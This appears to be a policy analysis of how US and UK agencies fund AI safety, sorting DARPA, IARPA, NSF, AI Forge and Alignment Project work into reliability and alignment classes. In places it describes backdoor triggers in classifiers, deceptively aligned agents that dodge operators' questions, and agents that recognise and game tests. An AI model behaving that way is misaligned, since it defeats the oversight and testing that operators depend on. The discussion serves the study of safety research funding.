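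DARPA then tested whether this work helped people. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek reports user studies with 12,700 participants. They preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of understanding them could make people perform worse.

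In one study, radiologists checked scans for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, aided by explanations that showed similar scans from the AI's training data. They got better at predicting the AI's verdict than at judging whether the patient had the condition. This is a success for explainability because the doctors learned how the AI behaves, but patients need an accurate diagnosis.

About 85 percent of the 12,700 participants worked without supervision, on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The studies are therefore decent evidence about people in general and weaker evidence about soldiers under fire. They were also studies of operators, so XAI belongs with near-term reliability. (Some of the techniques had side benefits. One of them, which checks whether a classifier is looking at the right part of a picture, raised accuracy at telling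 aircraft apart from 87.5 to 88.9 percent.)

DARPA's Assured Autonomy, another older programme, sought mathematical models and evidence that testers could use to judge autonomous machines. GARD, or Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, worked on defences against attacks on AI systems and their data. The "deception" in its name refers to an enemy deceiving the AI, not an AI deceiving its owner, so a keyword search for deceptive alignment would pick up GARD by mistake. Both programmes count as near-term reliability.

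TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the spy agencies' counterpart to DARPA, aims to detect models that somebody has sabotaged. For example, an enemy might slip doctored photographs into a classifier's training data so that it labels any tank with a yellow square on it as a lorry. The classifier works normally when the square is absent, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

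In a joint project with XAI, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that alters images until a suspect classifier changes its answer. The user can guess from the alterations what the trigger might look like, then test those guesses. Turek reports that in September 2020 a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors of the time did alone. The researchers also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so people other than the saboteur could exploit a sabotaged model.

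TrojAI is shared work, like other searches for hidden behaviour. That doesn't settle whether its methods would also catch a model that learned to deceive without a saboteur.

IARPA's BENGAL programme (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), announced in 2023, aims to let analysts use chatbots despite their tendency to make things up, pick up biases or leak information. Most of that is near-term reliability work, although a project on models that leak secrets deliberately would also be relevant to superhuman alignment.

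### What DARPA is buying now

AI Quantified has the most interesting mathematics. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* compares current testing to giving AI systems quizzes meant for people, and points out that a model may answer differently if somebody rewords the question. The programme's aim is mathematical guarantees about when a generative AI system will or won't show a given ability. One of the tools that DARPA suggests in its call for proposals is Lipschitz continuity. A function f has this property if, for some number L and any two inputs x and y:

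|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

In other words, the output can't change more than L times as fast as the input. Suppose L is 2 and a classifier labels a picture "tank" whenever its score is above zero. If a tested picture scores 6, every picture within a distance of 3 must also get the label "tank", including untested ones. The guarantee doesn't cover pictures further away, where a hidden trigger might be, and for large models the best provable L is often so big that the guaranteed distance is tiny.

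HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* gives 15 January 2025 as the start date for contractors' budgets under the AIQ programme, which has two phases. Some teams develop theories that predict what a model will do. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes the toolkit that the software company is building to test those theories. In the abstract of *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a talk about the programme's first year, Shafto writes that there is essentially no way to guarantee, or even predict, how a model will perform once in use.

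AI Quantified is hard to classify, but "shared work" seems a better label than "certification". A guarantee that holds outside the test becomes more valuable as models get better at recognising tests. Still, the promised performance bounds sound like certification, so a stricter reader could reasonably disagree.

SABER is aimed at systems that the armed forces could field within the next few years, according to Executive Gov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. BAE Systems won a contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a contractor asked whether the programme covered language models or other foundation models, and DARPA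 answered no. It covers only AI that classifies things or helps steer, which has little capacity to scheme. Yet four months before that answer, the same office had told contractors that nobody had a reliable way to control language models, and that someone could break GPT-3.5's safeguards with ten examples and 20 cents.

SABER's red team will share its findings with the teams that build the drones, but the programme doesn't pay to make the drones more robust. DARPA writes that it "is not interested in defense". Contractors need secret clearances to take part in the exercises, and DARPA must approve anything they want to publish. In the joint-product model's terms, nearly all of the benefit is private.

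DARPA launched the newest programme, CLARA, in February 2026 because it thinks companies build AI the wrong way round, starting with a language model and adding logical reasoning afterwards (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). CLARA's teams have to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which is software that draws conclusions from explicit rules, one step at a time. A planning system might use machine learning to estimate that a bridge has a 10 percent chance of collapsing under a convoy, and then apply a rule against routes with a risk above 5 percent. An officer who wondered why the convoy was taking a longer route could read every step of the reasoning.

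Each CLARA project can receive up to $2 million for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase, and DARPA ties payments to milestones such as demonstrations, reports and hackathons. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, the teams must produce open-source software. The suggested uses are military planning, medical decisions and supply chains.

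CLARA is near-term reliability work, because DARPA asks for explanations that people can follow in jobs that people already do. The case for calling it superhuman alignment is that if a very capable system had to prove each of its conclusions, a simple program could check the proofs, and people could supervise work they didn't understand.

| Programme | Agency and dates | What it pays or paid for | How it measures success | Class |
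|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA, 2017–2021 | Explanations for operators and analysts | User studies with 12,700 people | Near-term reliability |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA, before 2025 | Models and evidence for testing self-guided machines | Evidence that testers can use | Near-term reliability |
| GARD | DARPA, before 2025 | Defences against attacks on AI and its data | Resistance to attack | Near-term reliability |
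| TrojAI | IARPA, under way by 2020 | Detection of sabotaged models | Share of sabotaged models found | Shared work |
| BENGAL | IARPA, announced 2023 | Safer use of flawed language models by analysts | Measures of each flaw | Near-term reliability |
| AI Quantified | DARPA, from 2025 | Mathematical guarantees for generative AI | Whether the theories predict model behaviour | Shared work (arguable) |
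| SABER | DARPA, from 2025 | A red team for battlefield AI | Red team score 40 percent above baseline | Near-term reliability |
| CLARA | DARPA, from 2026 | Machine learning combined with checkable reasoning | Demonstrations and benchmarks | Near-term reliability |

Six of the eight programmes are near-term reliability, two are shared work and none is superhuman alignment. If AI Quantified were reclassified as near-term reliability, there would be seven near-term programmes and one shared, and still none on superhuman alignment. The programmes aren't weighted by dollars, so one big contract could outweigh several small ones.

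DARPA's own list of threats from November 2024 is a fair baseline for judging its later programmes. It includes agents that deceive users and recognise tests, as well as more ordinary problems such as made-up answers and poisoned data. SABER and CLARA, which DARPA launched afterwards, both deal with the ordinary problems, so they tilt towards near-term reliability compared with the list. AI Forge, which DARPA runs with civilian partners, is a partial exception because it asks for scalable oversight.

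But military need may not explain the tilt. DARPA's stated mission in AI is to invent things that no one else will, and its officials may assume that the companies building language models will align them. That would be free-riding on industry rather than on another country. The officials also had a reason not to hurry. In 2024 they called the difficulty of planning the "saving grace so far" and cited a study in which only 12 percent of GPT-4's plans worked. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so any official who relied on that result should have changed their mind.

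Some money for distant problems may also reach researchers by other routes. DARPA has a scheme for exploratory projects that start within three months of the announcement and have 18 months to show whether an idea is feasible. The Defense Department also gives universities grants for basic research, which doesn't have to meet an immediate military need. Ventsias (2026) describes a recent grant of $7.5 million over five years to a group led from Rutgers University. But its subject is reliable reasoning, much like CLARA's, and the group plans to test its software on autonomous systems and emergency response.

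### How much of the AI budget is this?

DARPA says in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* that it has invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 through a campaign called AI Next. About 70 percent of the agency's programmes use AI in some way. The $2 billion covers AI of every kind, including AI that flies fighter aircraft or tracks propaganda, so it should not be read as safety spending.

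Official budgets don't give much detail either. According to HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*, DARPA requested $345.6 million in the 2026 fiscal year for a budget line that combines AI with electronics, quantum science, new materials and cyber technology. That line alone doesn't show what share goes to reliability or alignment.

The safety projects are small next to the Pentagon's other spending plans. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $343.7 billion for research, development and testing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the Pentagon also asked for $4.2 billion for a new item, Sovereign AI Infrastructure, which had received nothing in either of the previous two years. That request is larger than DARPA's entire 2024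 budget of $4.1 billion and would pay for 2,100 CLARA projects at the maximum price. Congress may not grant it, because all of the money depends on a special budget bill.

None of IARPA's latest AI programmes is about safety. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) lists the five launched in April 2026. One helps engineers design circuits, one answers intelligence questions from satellite data, and one interprets slang and coded language. Another uses a video's sounds and images to work out where it was filmed, and the fifth assesses people's neurological conditions from video. The satellite programme will use AI agents, which somebody will presumably have to make dependable, but IARPA is paying for the intelligence they gather.

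Compared with TrojAI and BENGAL, these five programmes tilt away from every class of safety research. They may not be typical of what IARPA funds, because they are only one batch from a scheme meant to turn commercial technology into working prototypes quickly.

### Does the arms race erode reliability too?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think that armed forces increasingly neglect even reliability, which the usual worry assumes they look after. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that talk of a race with China lowers the safety standard that officials require before they use a system.

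Their argument starts with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped invent modern risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He thought experts should estimate the risks and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level people accept in everyday life. Engineers could then work backwards from such a limit to calculate how often each part could be allowed to fail.

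Safety engineers still work this way. At the lowest of four standard levels, a safety function may fail up to one in 10 times it is needed, and at the highest, at most one in 10,000. Khlaaf and West complain that nobody has set such limits for military AI. Companies instead test their models on general tasks and puzzles, which Khlaaf and West compare to certifying an aircraft without knowing what kind of aircraft it is.

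Their main example is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence. They say it tested general capabilities instead of using established defence methods, and ended with the creation of the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a new unit for quick experiments with users. They admit that few details are public about how the unit will conduct tests. The example therefore shows a preference for speed more clearly than it shows a lower standard.

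Khlaaf and West don't side with people who want more money for superhuman alignment. They put "existential" risk in quotation marks and blame AI safety organisations, along with the companies, for the shift to vaguer safety methods. If they are right, alignment research has helped to weaken reliability. But their evidence is about the standards systems must meet before use, not about research grants. The Pentagon could spend heavily on robustness research and still use drones in battle without testing their robustness.

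Bastian's slides for SABER support them from inside the Pentagon. In March 2025 he told contractors that armies were using battlefield AI "without knowing the risks". He also wrote that the department had no testing ground where a red team could attack AI systems by physical, electronic and digital means together, and no proper guidelines for certifying such a team. He was promoting his own programme, so he had a reason to stress the gap. Still, a department that favoured reliability above all would probably have filled it already.

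The Pentagon has also cut the number of people who test its weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the 1980s to check, independently of the armed services, whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The office's budget still has its own section in *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published by the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), but that doesn't show whether the office has enough testers left to examine AI.

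Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other people's work and slowed the delivery of good weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services do have their own test agencies. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department argued more broadly that delay is more dangerous than imperfect alignment.

This argument has some merit. Suppose an army flies 100 missions a year in a three-year war. Drones that are ready now and succeed 80 percent of the time will complete 240 missions and fail 60. Drones that succeed 95 percent of the time but need two years of testing first will complete 95 and fail five. The later drones could still be the better choice if failures kill civilians.

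The case for speed also assumes that engineers will see failures in time to fix them. They can see the drone fail in fog and fix it between missions. But a classifier with a hidden trigger can seem to work until an enemy uses the trigger, and the enemy can wait until a failure would do the most damage. The problem would be even worse with an agent that behaves well only while people are watching. So fielding a system now and fixing it later is reasonable for some near-term reliability problems, but not for the failures that TrojAI looks for.

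On balance, the evidence fits a tilt toward near-term reliability in research, and neglect of both reliability and superhuman alignment when AI is deployed. DARPA's and IARPA's AI safety programmes focus mostly on near-term reliability and not at all on superhuman alignment, which is lopsided compared with DARPA's own list of threats. Reliability also seems short of money and staff, at least relative to how fast the Pentagon wants to deploy AI, but the evidence for this is limited to one programme's slides, one staff cut and AI Now's reading of one task force. The Pentagon has been cutting staff who test AI, whereas it should have plenty of them by now if military competition had simply moved money from alignment to reliability.

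## What do American civilian agencies and the AI Forge programme pay for?

The National Science Foundation (NSF) does not field weapons, so its grants help to show whether military need explains the Pentagon's choices. The NSF's 2023 AI safety programme seems to have funded much the same mix of research as the Pentagon has.

NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February of that year, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A learning-enabled system contains at least one part trained on data, so the term covers anything from a self-driving car to a chatbot. NSF ran the programme with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so it presumably hoped the research would also apply to more advanced systems. HigherGov's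 *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* puts the planned total at $20 million.

On its programme page, the NSF cited the growing size and abilities of AI systems as a reason to worry about their safety. It wanted systems that cope with extreme events, and ways to monitor them for strange or unsafe behaviour. It also wanted researchers to study a model's internal logic to find problems that black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, would miss. Coping with extreme events is near-term reliability, while studying internal logic is relevant to both reliability and superhuman alignment, so the call left room for alignment work too.

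The NSF announced $10.9 million for the first round. The money went to 11 projects, according to the GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania whose members won two of the grants. One of the Penn projects connects a system's design before use with the changes the system makes while running, so that each can correct the other. ExecutiveGov lists three more projects, on algorithms that take safety into account as they learn, distributional reinforcement learning and specification-guided reinforcement learning.

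Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results. Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the whole range of results an action might have, rather than only the average. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between a route that always takes 10 minutes and a shortcut that takes 8 minutes 99 times in 100 and three hours the other time. The shortcut averages about 9.7 minutes, so a robot that compared only averages would take it, while one that used the whole range could avoid it because of the rare long delay. In specification-guided learning, the designer writes a precise rule, such as "never enter a crossing when a train is near", and training steers the system towards obeying it.

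Both methods require someone to define failure in advance. That is easy enough for a robot stuck on a railway line, but much harder for the research agent whose proofs nobody can follow, because a subtle hole in a proof doesn't break any rule that a designer could have written down.

The same partnership supports a fifth grant, which tests its methods on small self-driving cars. GrantEngine lists it at up to $400,000, running until July 2027. All five projects are near-term reliability work. DARPA's AI Quantified counted as shared work partly because models may learn to recognise tests, but that reason probably doesn't apply to small self-driving cars.

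Four of the 11 first-round projects is a small sample. The other seven could all be on interpretability, in which case near-term reliability would make up only 36 percent of the round. Still, it's striking that the examples lean so heavily toward near-term reliability, given that Open Philanthropy has no military and gave the money because of risks from advanced AI.

The most likely explanation is that the NSF could only choose among the proposals it received. Many of the American academics who could promise provable safety in 2023 worked on robots and control engineering, and proposed what they knew how to do. If so, the tilt in these grants owes more to the supply of researchers than to national interest. Holmström and Milgrom's point about measurement also fits, since reviewers can judge a promise to keep a car on its track more easily than a promise to align a superhuman system.

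The NSF has since archived the programme. The January 2024 deadline was the last in the call, although some of the grants are still running. The programme was a small part of the NSF's AI spending even at its start. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports more than $800 million for AI-related work in the 2023 fiscal year, and the first round came to about 1.4 percent of that. According to the same report, the programme aimed to bring civil engineers' culture of safety to software. That is a good aim, but AI systems are harder to inspect and understand than bridges.

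CAISI is mainly a testing and standards body, not a source of research grants. Its tests of current models count as near-term reliability, except for any that look for hidden behaviour. CAISI influences what others study partly through AI Forge.

### One clause in the AI Action Plan

AI Forge resulted from a clause in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The clause called for DARPA, together with CAISI and the NSF, to lead a technology programme on interpretability, control systems and robustness to attack. DARPA reprints it in its guide for applicants.

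The clause doesn't mention alignment or scalable oversight, but it doesn't rule them out. Two of its three subjects, interpretability and control, consist largely of work relevant to both near-term reliability and superhuman alignment. The clause therefore left most of the choice between the two to whoever filled in the details.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop where eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges. DARPA also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan. It published the list of challenges on 1 June 2026 and plans to revise it every six months.

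The NSF's earlier partnership with Open Philanthropy was about safety in general, but the NSF announced AI Forge as a way to speed up breakthroughs "for national security". GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors of AI Forge, of which only the NSF and CAISI are civilian. The others include the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and IARPA.

So a military tilt, if there is one, seems most likely to appear in AI Forge. Here are its fifteen challenges from June, sorted by what each would deliver.

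| Challenge | Aim | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability 1 | Find the mechanisms inside a model that cause its decisions | Shared work | A hidden goal would be one of those causes |
| Interpretability 2 | Trace failures that appear only after many steps | Near-term reliability (arguable) | The work starts from a failure somebody has noticed |
| Interpretability 3 | Produce explanations automatically for different users | Near-term reliability | Operators get reasons for outputs |
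| Interpretability 4 | Follow an agent's goals, plans and memory | Shared work | A wrong goal does more damage in a more capable agent |
| Interpretability 5 | Judge scientific results from systems that surpass experts | Superhuman alignment | People can't check the results unaided |
| Control 1 | Keep a model to its operator's intent and have it ask when unsure | Shared work | A better model may pursue a wrong goal more effectively |
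| Control 2 | Record where components came from and what has changed | Near-term reliability | Officials learn exactly what they are approving |
| Control 3 | Contain an agent that may not be trustworthy | Shared work | Containment gets harder as agents get more capable |
| Control 4 | Correct or pause an agent while it works | Shared work (arguable) | Faster, more independent agents are harder to stop |
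| Control 5 | Predict from tests how an agent will behave in use | Shared work | More capable agents may recognise tests |
| Robustness 1 | Withstand sabotaged training data | Shared work (arguable) | Part of the job is finding hidden behaviour |
| Robustness 2 | Hold off attackers who learn from each attempt | Near-term reliability | The threat is an enemy, not the system's own goals |
| Robustness 3 | Keep a group of agents working when an enemy controls some | Near-term reliability | The threat is again an enemy |
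| Robustness 4 | Protect systems that keep learning in the field | Near-term reliability | The system keeps its intended performance |
| Robustness 5 | Measure robustness credibly | Near-term reliability | Officials can use the results for certification |

Seven challenges concern near-term reliability, seven are shared work and one concerns superhuman alignment. Three of these classifications are arguable. The strictest reading gives nine near-term challenges and five shared, and the most generous gives six near-term and eight shared, with one on superhuman alignment in both cases.

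AI Forge is less tilted towards near-term reliability than the eight earlier defence and intelligence programmes, six of which focused on near-term problems and none on superhuman AI. It also looks less tilted than the sample of NSF grants, which is the opposite of what you'd expect if defence agencies wanted reliability and civilian agencies wanted alignment. The comparison with the NSF isn't quite fair, though, because the NSF's awards came out of a broader call, and AI Forge's awards may narrow in the same way. AI also progressed in the three years between the two, so a programme manager in 2023 had fewer AI agents to worry about.

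### How much does the mission shape the research?

DARPA mentions operators, missions and contested environments on almost every page of the guide. It wants AI that can be used where lives are at stake, work with old equipment and pass strict certification. Someone who read only the introduction would expect the guide to list fifteen ways to make military systems such as drones more dependable.

But the guide also covers problems that alignment researchers will recognise. Under the first control challenge, DARPA distinguishes two ways for a system to end up with the wrong objective. In misspecification, the training rewards something other than what people wanted, as with the robotic arm that learned to look as if it was grasping objects. In goal misgeneralisation, the system does well in training, but a change in the situation reveals that it learned a different objective.

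Suppose a supply drone trains at bases where the field hospital always has a white roof, and it delivers medicine there perfectly. It then flies to a base where the hospital is brown and the ammunition store is white, and delivers the medicine to the ammunition store. The drone still flies skilfully, so improving its flying would not correct the error.

DARPA wants models that detect when a situation is beyond their competence and stop to ask for guidance. This could work very well for the drone, because an unfamiliar base is a reasonable cause for uncertainty. It would work less well for a model that was confident in the wrong goal, and it wouldn't work at all for a deceptively aligned model, which can identify what its operators want and would avoid their questions. The challenge is shared work because it deals with a failure that can get worse with capability, but it addresses only part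 of superhuman alignment.

DARPA also addresses evaluation awareness. It warns that capable agents can game a test if they learn that they are in one, and it wants tests for deception and for goals that drift over time. It also wants estimates of how often an agent will fail in rare, catastrophic ways, which ordinary testing measures poorly. If an agent fails catastrophically once in 10,000 missions, 1,000 test missions will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. More tests would eventually reveal it, but even a million might not be enough if the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

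An officer about to send an AI agent into battle and someone worried about superhuman systems both have good reason to care about evaluation awareness, and they need much the same research on it. This is decent evidence for Rosenblatt and Berg's view that a state that understood its own interests would pay for alignment.

Each motive concerns a different reason why people can't supervise a system. DARPA says national security needs AI that acts faster than traditional human oversight allows, which is a problem of speed. If a missile-defence system classifies 200 objects a second, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, but an analyst can replay the recording the next morning and find the mistakes. Even an extra year wouldn't help people check the research agent's proofs. An army that solved the speed problem might think it had solved oversight, and so have no reason to work on the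 harder problem.

The mission also rules out some answers. DARPA wants containment and correction that don't reduce an agent's effectiveness. That is reasonable for an army, but it would put a research team at a disadvantage if its much safer design made the agent slower. The fourth robustness challenge concerns systems that keep learning from new data after deployment. DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", which settles a question that a safety researcher might have wanted to study. A system that keeps learning is no longer quite the system that somebody tested, which matters a lot if you are worried that its goals will change.

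AI Forge includes alignment problems despite its military mission, but that mission limits which solutions are welcome. A list of the programme's challenges can't show this subtler tilt.

The one superhuman challenge has a different national motive. DARPA wants AI to speed up scientific discovery in fields from chemistry to space science and AI itself, but it sees that models are starting to surpass the experts who would normally check their work. It therefore wants better ways to combine human and machine judgements, including those of AI systems that judge other AI systems, and ways to test how good those judges are.

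Testing the judges is the difficult part. If a researcher plants 100 mistakes in AI-written proofs and an AI judge catches 90, the judge is good at catching mistakes that a person could think of. It may catch far fewer of the mistakes that a system better than any expert makes by itself, and fewer still of any that the system makes on purpose. A project on this problem would be superhuman alignment in the full sense, because the same judge could supervise the system's training as well as its results. A project that compared a chemistry model's predictions with laboratory results would fit under the same heading, but it would be near-term reliability.

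### Who will get the money?

The rules for applicants will affect the mix of funded research as much as the list of challenges will. According to GovSignals, a university may submit only one five-page abstract per cycle, on a single challenge. Riverside Research, which administers the awards, passes the abstracts to a governing council, which invites some of the teams to a pitch day and then picks the winners. Each winning team has 12 months, at the end of which it gives the council a demonstration.

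The limit of one abstract is probably bad for superhuman alignment. A large university may have a dozen groups that could work on AI Forge's challenges, and its administrators have to choose one. They'll want the group most likely to win. Because so many sponsors come from the armed forces and intelligence agencies, a group that can demonstrate a sturdier drone within a year will seem a safer choice than one with an idea about proofs. But administrators might instead expect other universities to submit robustness projects, and choose a more unusual challenge because it has less competition.

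Other AI Forge rules benefit other countries too. Teams are supposed to release their work under permissive open-source licences, and DARPA treats it as fundamental research. SABER, by contrast, is secretive. In the joint-product model, AI Forge produces a large public benefit, even from its military challenges, because a Chinese or French laboratory could use the results.

DARPA presumably accepts this because it wants American companies to use the results. It hopes that early government research will make these problems less risky for companies, which will then invest in them. It advertises the programme to companies as a chance to gain "national security credibility" and to use the talent of top universities. If the plan works, AI Forge's small grants could move a lot of private money towards whichever challenges the council funded first.

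Interest seems strong. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information and takes them as proof of urgent national demand, though universities also tend to respond when an agency offers them money. The first cycle has closed, but DARPA doesn't appear to have named any winners.

### The second list

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* sets out a later, shorter list of nine challenges, grouped under the original three headings and a new one, AI assurance.

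The newer list has no date, but it appeared between late August and early October 2026. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* still had fifteen challenges in late August. The page with the newer list uses CAISI's new name, CAISSI, which agencies had no reason to use before the president's order of 29 September, so the text around the list dates from the end of that period or later. The list came out earlier than the six-monthly schedule implied, since six months from June would be December. DARPA's own programme page still had the original three headings in October.

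| Second-cycle challenge | Class | Closest match in June |
|---|---|---|
| Predict emerging failure | Shared work | Interpretability 1 |
| Establish causal accountability | Near-term reliability (arguable) | Interpretability 2 |
| Enforce authorised bounds | Shared work | Control 3 |
| Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Shared work | Control 1 |
| Control autonomous research and experimentation | Shared work (arguable) | Part of Control 3 |
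| Preserve missions against adaptive adversaries | Near-term reliability | Robustness 2 |
| Keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption | Near-term reliability | Parts of Robustness 1 and 3 |
| Verify scientific outputs beyond human expertise | Superhuman alignment | Interpretability 5 |
| Maintain mission assurance over time | Near-term reliability (arguable) | Control 5 |

That gives four near-term challenges, four shared and one superhuman. There was also one superhuman alignment challenge in June, but its share has risen from 7 to 11 percent because the list is shorter. These classifications are less certain than June's, because a title may leave out much of what a challenge covers. If the assurance challenge still covers agents that recognise tests, as its closest match in June did, it belongs with shared work.

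The challenge on autonomous research affects the count most. GovSignals puts it under the question of how to keep authority over agents as "automated AI capabilities grow". A project to limit what a robot chemist may mix would be useful today and counts as shared work. A project to supervise an AI that designs its own successors would be close to the centre of superhuman alignment, since people might be unable to judge the research or its result. If the winning projects are of the second kind, superhuman alignment would have two of the nine challenges, or 22 percent.

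The idea behind this challenge is older than the summer's incidents with AI agents, and DARPA hasn't said that the challenge is a response to them. In the June guide, DARPA already wanted containment for an AI scientist that goes rogue, but only as an example within another challenge. The new list makes containment a separate challenge.

Attacks by adversaries have become less prominent, going from five of the fifteen challenges in June to two of the nine now. This may only reflect tidier drafting, since the remaining two are broad enough to include most of the old five. A team that wanted to work on sabotaged training data, for example, could probably still fit that work into one of the current challenges.

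The second list favours superhuman alignment a little more than the first, and both favour it much more than DARPA's earlier programmes did.

### Is this a lot of money?

A Department of War statement about its new agreement with the NSF lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the two agencies' joint interests. The statement, as reprinted in the Caribbean newspaper *The St. Kitts Nevis Observer*, doesn't specify how many years the money covers or how much each agency pays.

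GovSignals reports a first-cycle cap of $1.5 million per project, which includes salaries and overheads but not computing power. The full $40 million would pay for 26 projects at that cap. The same amount would pay for 53 of DARPA's smallest projects, at $750,000 each, or 13 at $3 million each.

Nobody has said how the money will be split among the challenges. An even split over the June list would give superhuman alignment $2.7 million. An even split over the second list would give it $4.4 million, or $8.9 million if the challenge on autonomous research counts as superhuman alignment too. The first two sums are smaller than the $5 million that Open Philanthropy gave the NSF in 2023.

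$40 million is also twice the planned budget of the NSF's old safety programme, so American spending on this kind of research has probably gone up. It looks small next to what the same agencies will spend on using AI. The Genesis Mission, which the administration set up in November 2025, applies AI to science and engineering, and the Department of Energy leads much of the work. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which relays a report from Science News, puts the department's total for the first year at $434 million, spread over 297 grants. That is almost eleven times AI Forge's budget. (Some of it pays for three-year projects, so the amount spent per year is lower.)

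Most of the grants are short. The Department of Energy made 278 awards in July 2026, and UW–Madison, which won five of them, is getting $500,000 to $750,000 for each nine-month project. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes the larger awards that came later, for work on fusion, particle accelerators, rare-earth metals and microchip design. One of the twelve projects, at Argonne National Laboratory, includes verifying scientific software, which is near-term reliability work. The rest mostly use AI to get research results.

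Other departments are also joining the Genesis Mission, bringing the total to more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of War plans to provide more than $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, according to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*. Its planned contribution to AI for science is more than 37 times the reported budget of AI Forge.

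NIST, which houses CAISI, has signed up too, with two projects that it will run with the nonprofit MITRE. NIST says one will use AI to help American factories make ten times as many drones within two years, and the other will build AI agents that detect cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals and repair the damage. Neither is AI safety research in any of the three classes, though the second could prevent a good deal of harm. Both last two years and have industrial customers waiting, so NIST will find it much easier to show results from them than CAISI would from studying deceptive alignment.

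Hardly any of the Genesis money goes to safety research, whether on alignment or reliability, so it isn't evidence of a tilt from one to the other. It does show how national interest affects the size of the safety budget. A government that wants scientific leadership can spend $434 million on discoveries and consider the money well spent, while research on whether to believe those discoveries is funded from a separate, much smaller budget.

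If AI Forge's funding were split evenly among its challenges, the one on verifying science beyond human expertise would get about 1 percent of what the Department of Energy is committing in Genesis's first year. How serious that gap is depends on how easily experiments can check the science. The fusion project builds a computer model of a real device, so engineers will discover errors when the device behaves differently. A method for extracting rare-earth metals can be tested by trying it. But one of the large awards goes to calculations about the behaviour of quarks, and UW–Madison has money to look for overlooked connections between areas of physics. Experiments may take years to test ideas like those, if they can test them at all, and until then physicists will have to rely on their own judgement or on another AI's.

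## Why does Britain pay for alignment research directly?

AI Forge has one challenge about checking work that is beyond human experts. Britain has a whole fund for problems like that, the Alignment Project. AISI, part of the government's science and technology department, launched it in July 2025. The fund suggests that national interest does not always turn governments away from superhuman alignment.

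The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million from an initial fund of £15 million. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute chose 60 projects in eight countries from a shortlist of 101, according to its announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 a project.

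Britain's funding is large by the standards of the field. Even the original £15 million was worth $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work and also Transformer's main funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

Before new partners joined the fund, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. The NSF may have favoured robots in 2023 because too few academics were offering anything else. But by 2025, a funder that asked for alignment proposals could get far more good ones than it could afford.

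### Who is paying?

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers. Only three are part of the British state: the institute itself, the public research funder UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for high-risk research. The others include Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The rest are mostly charities and investors.

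The official announcements give a figure only for OpenAI's contribution, £5.6 million, or about a fifth of the total. British public money therefore can't be more than £21.4 million, and is probably much less. If the £12 million that arrived after the launch all came from the new partners, none of which is a British public body, the British share is at most £15 million, and every pound from British taxpayers came with at least 80 pence from other funders.

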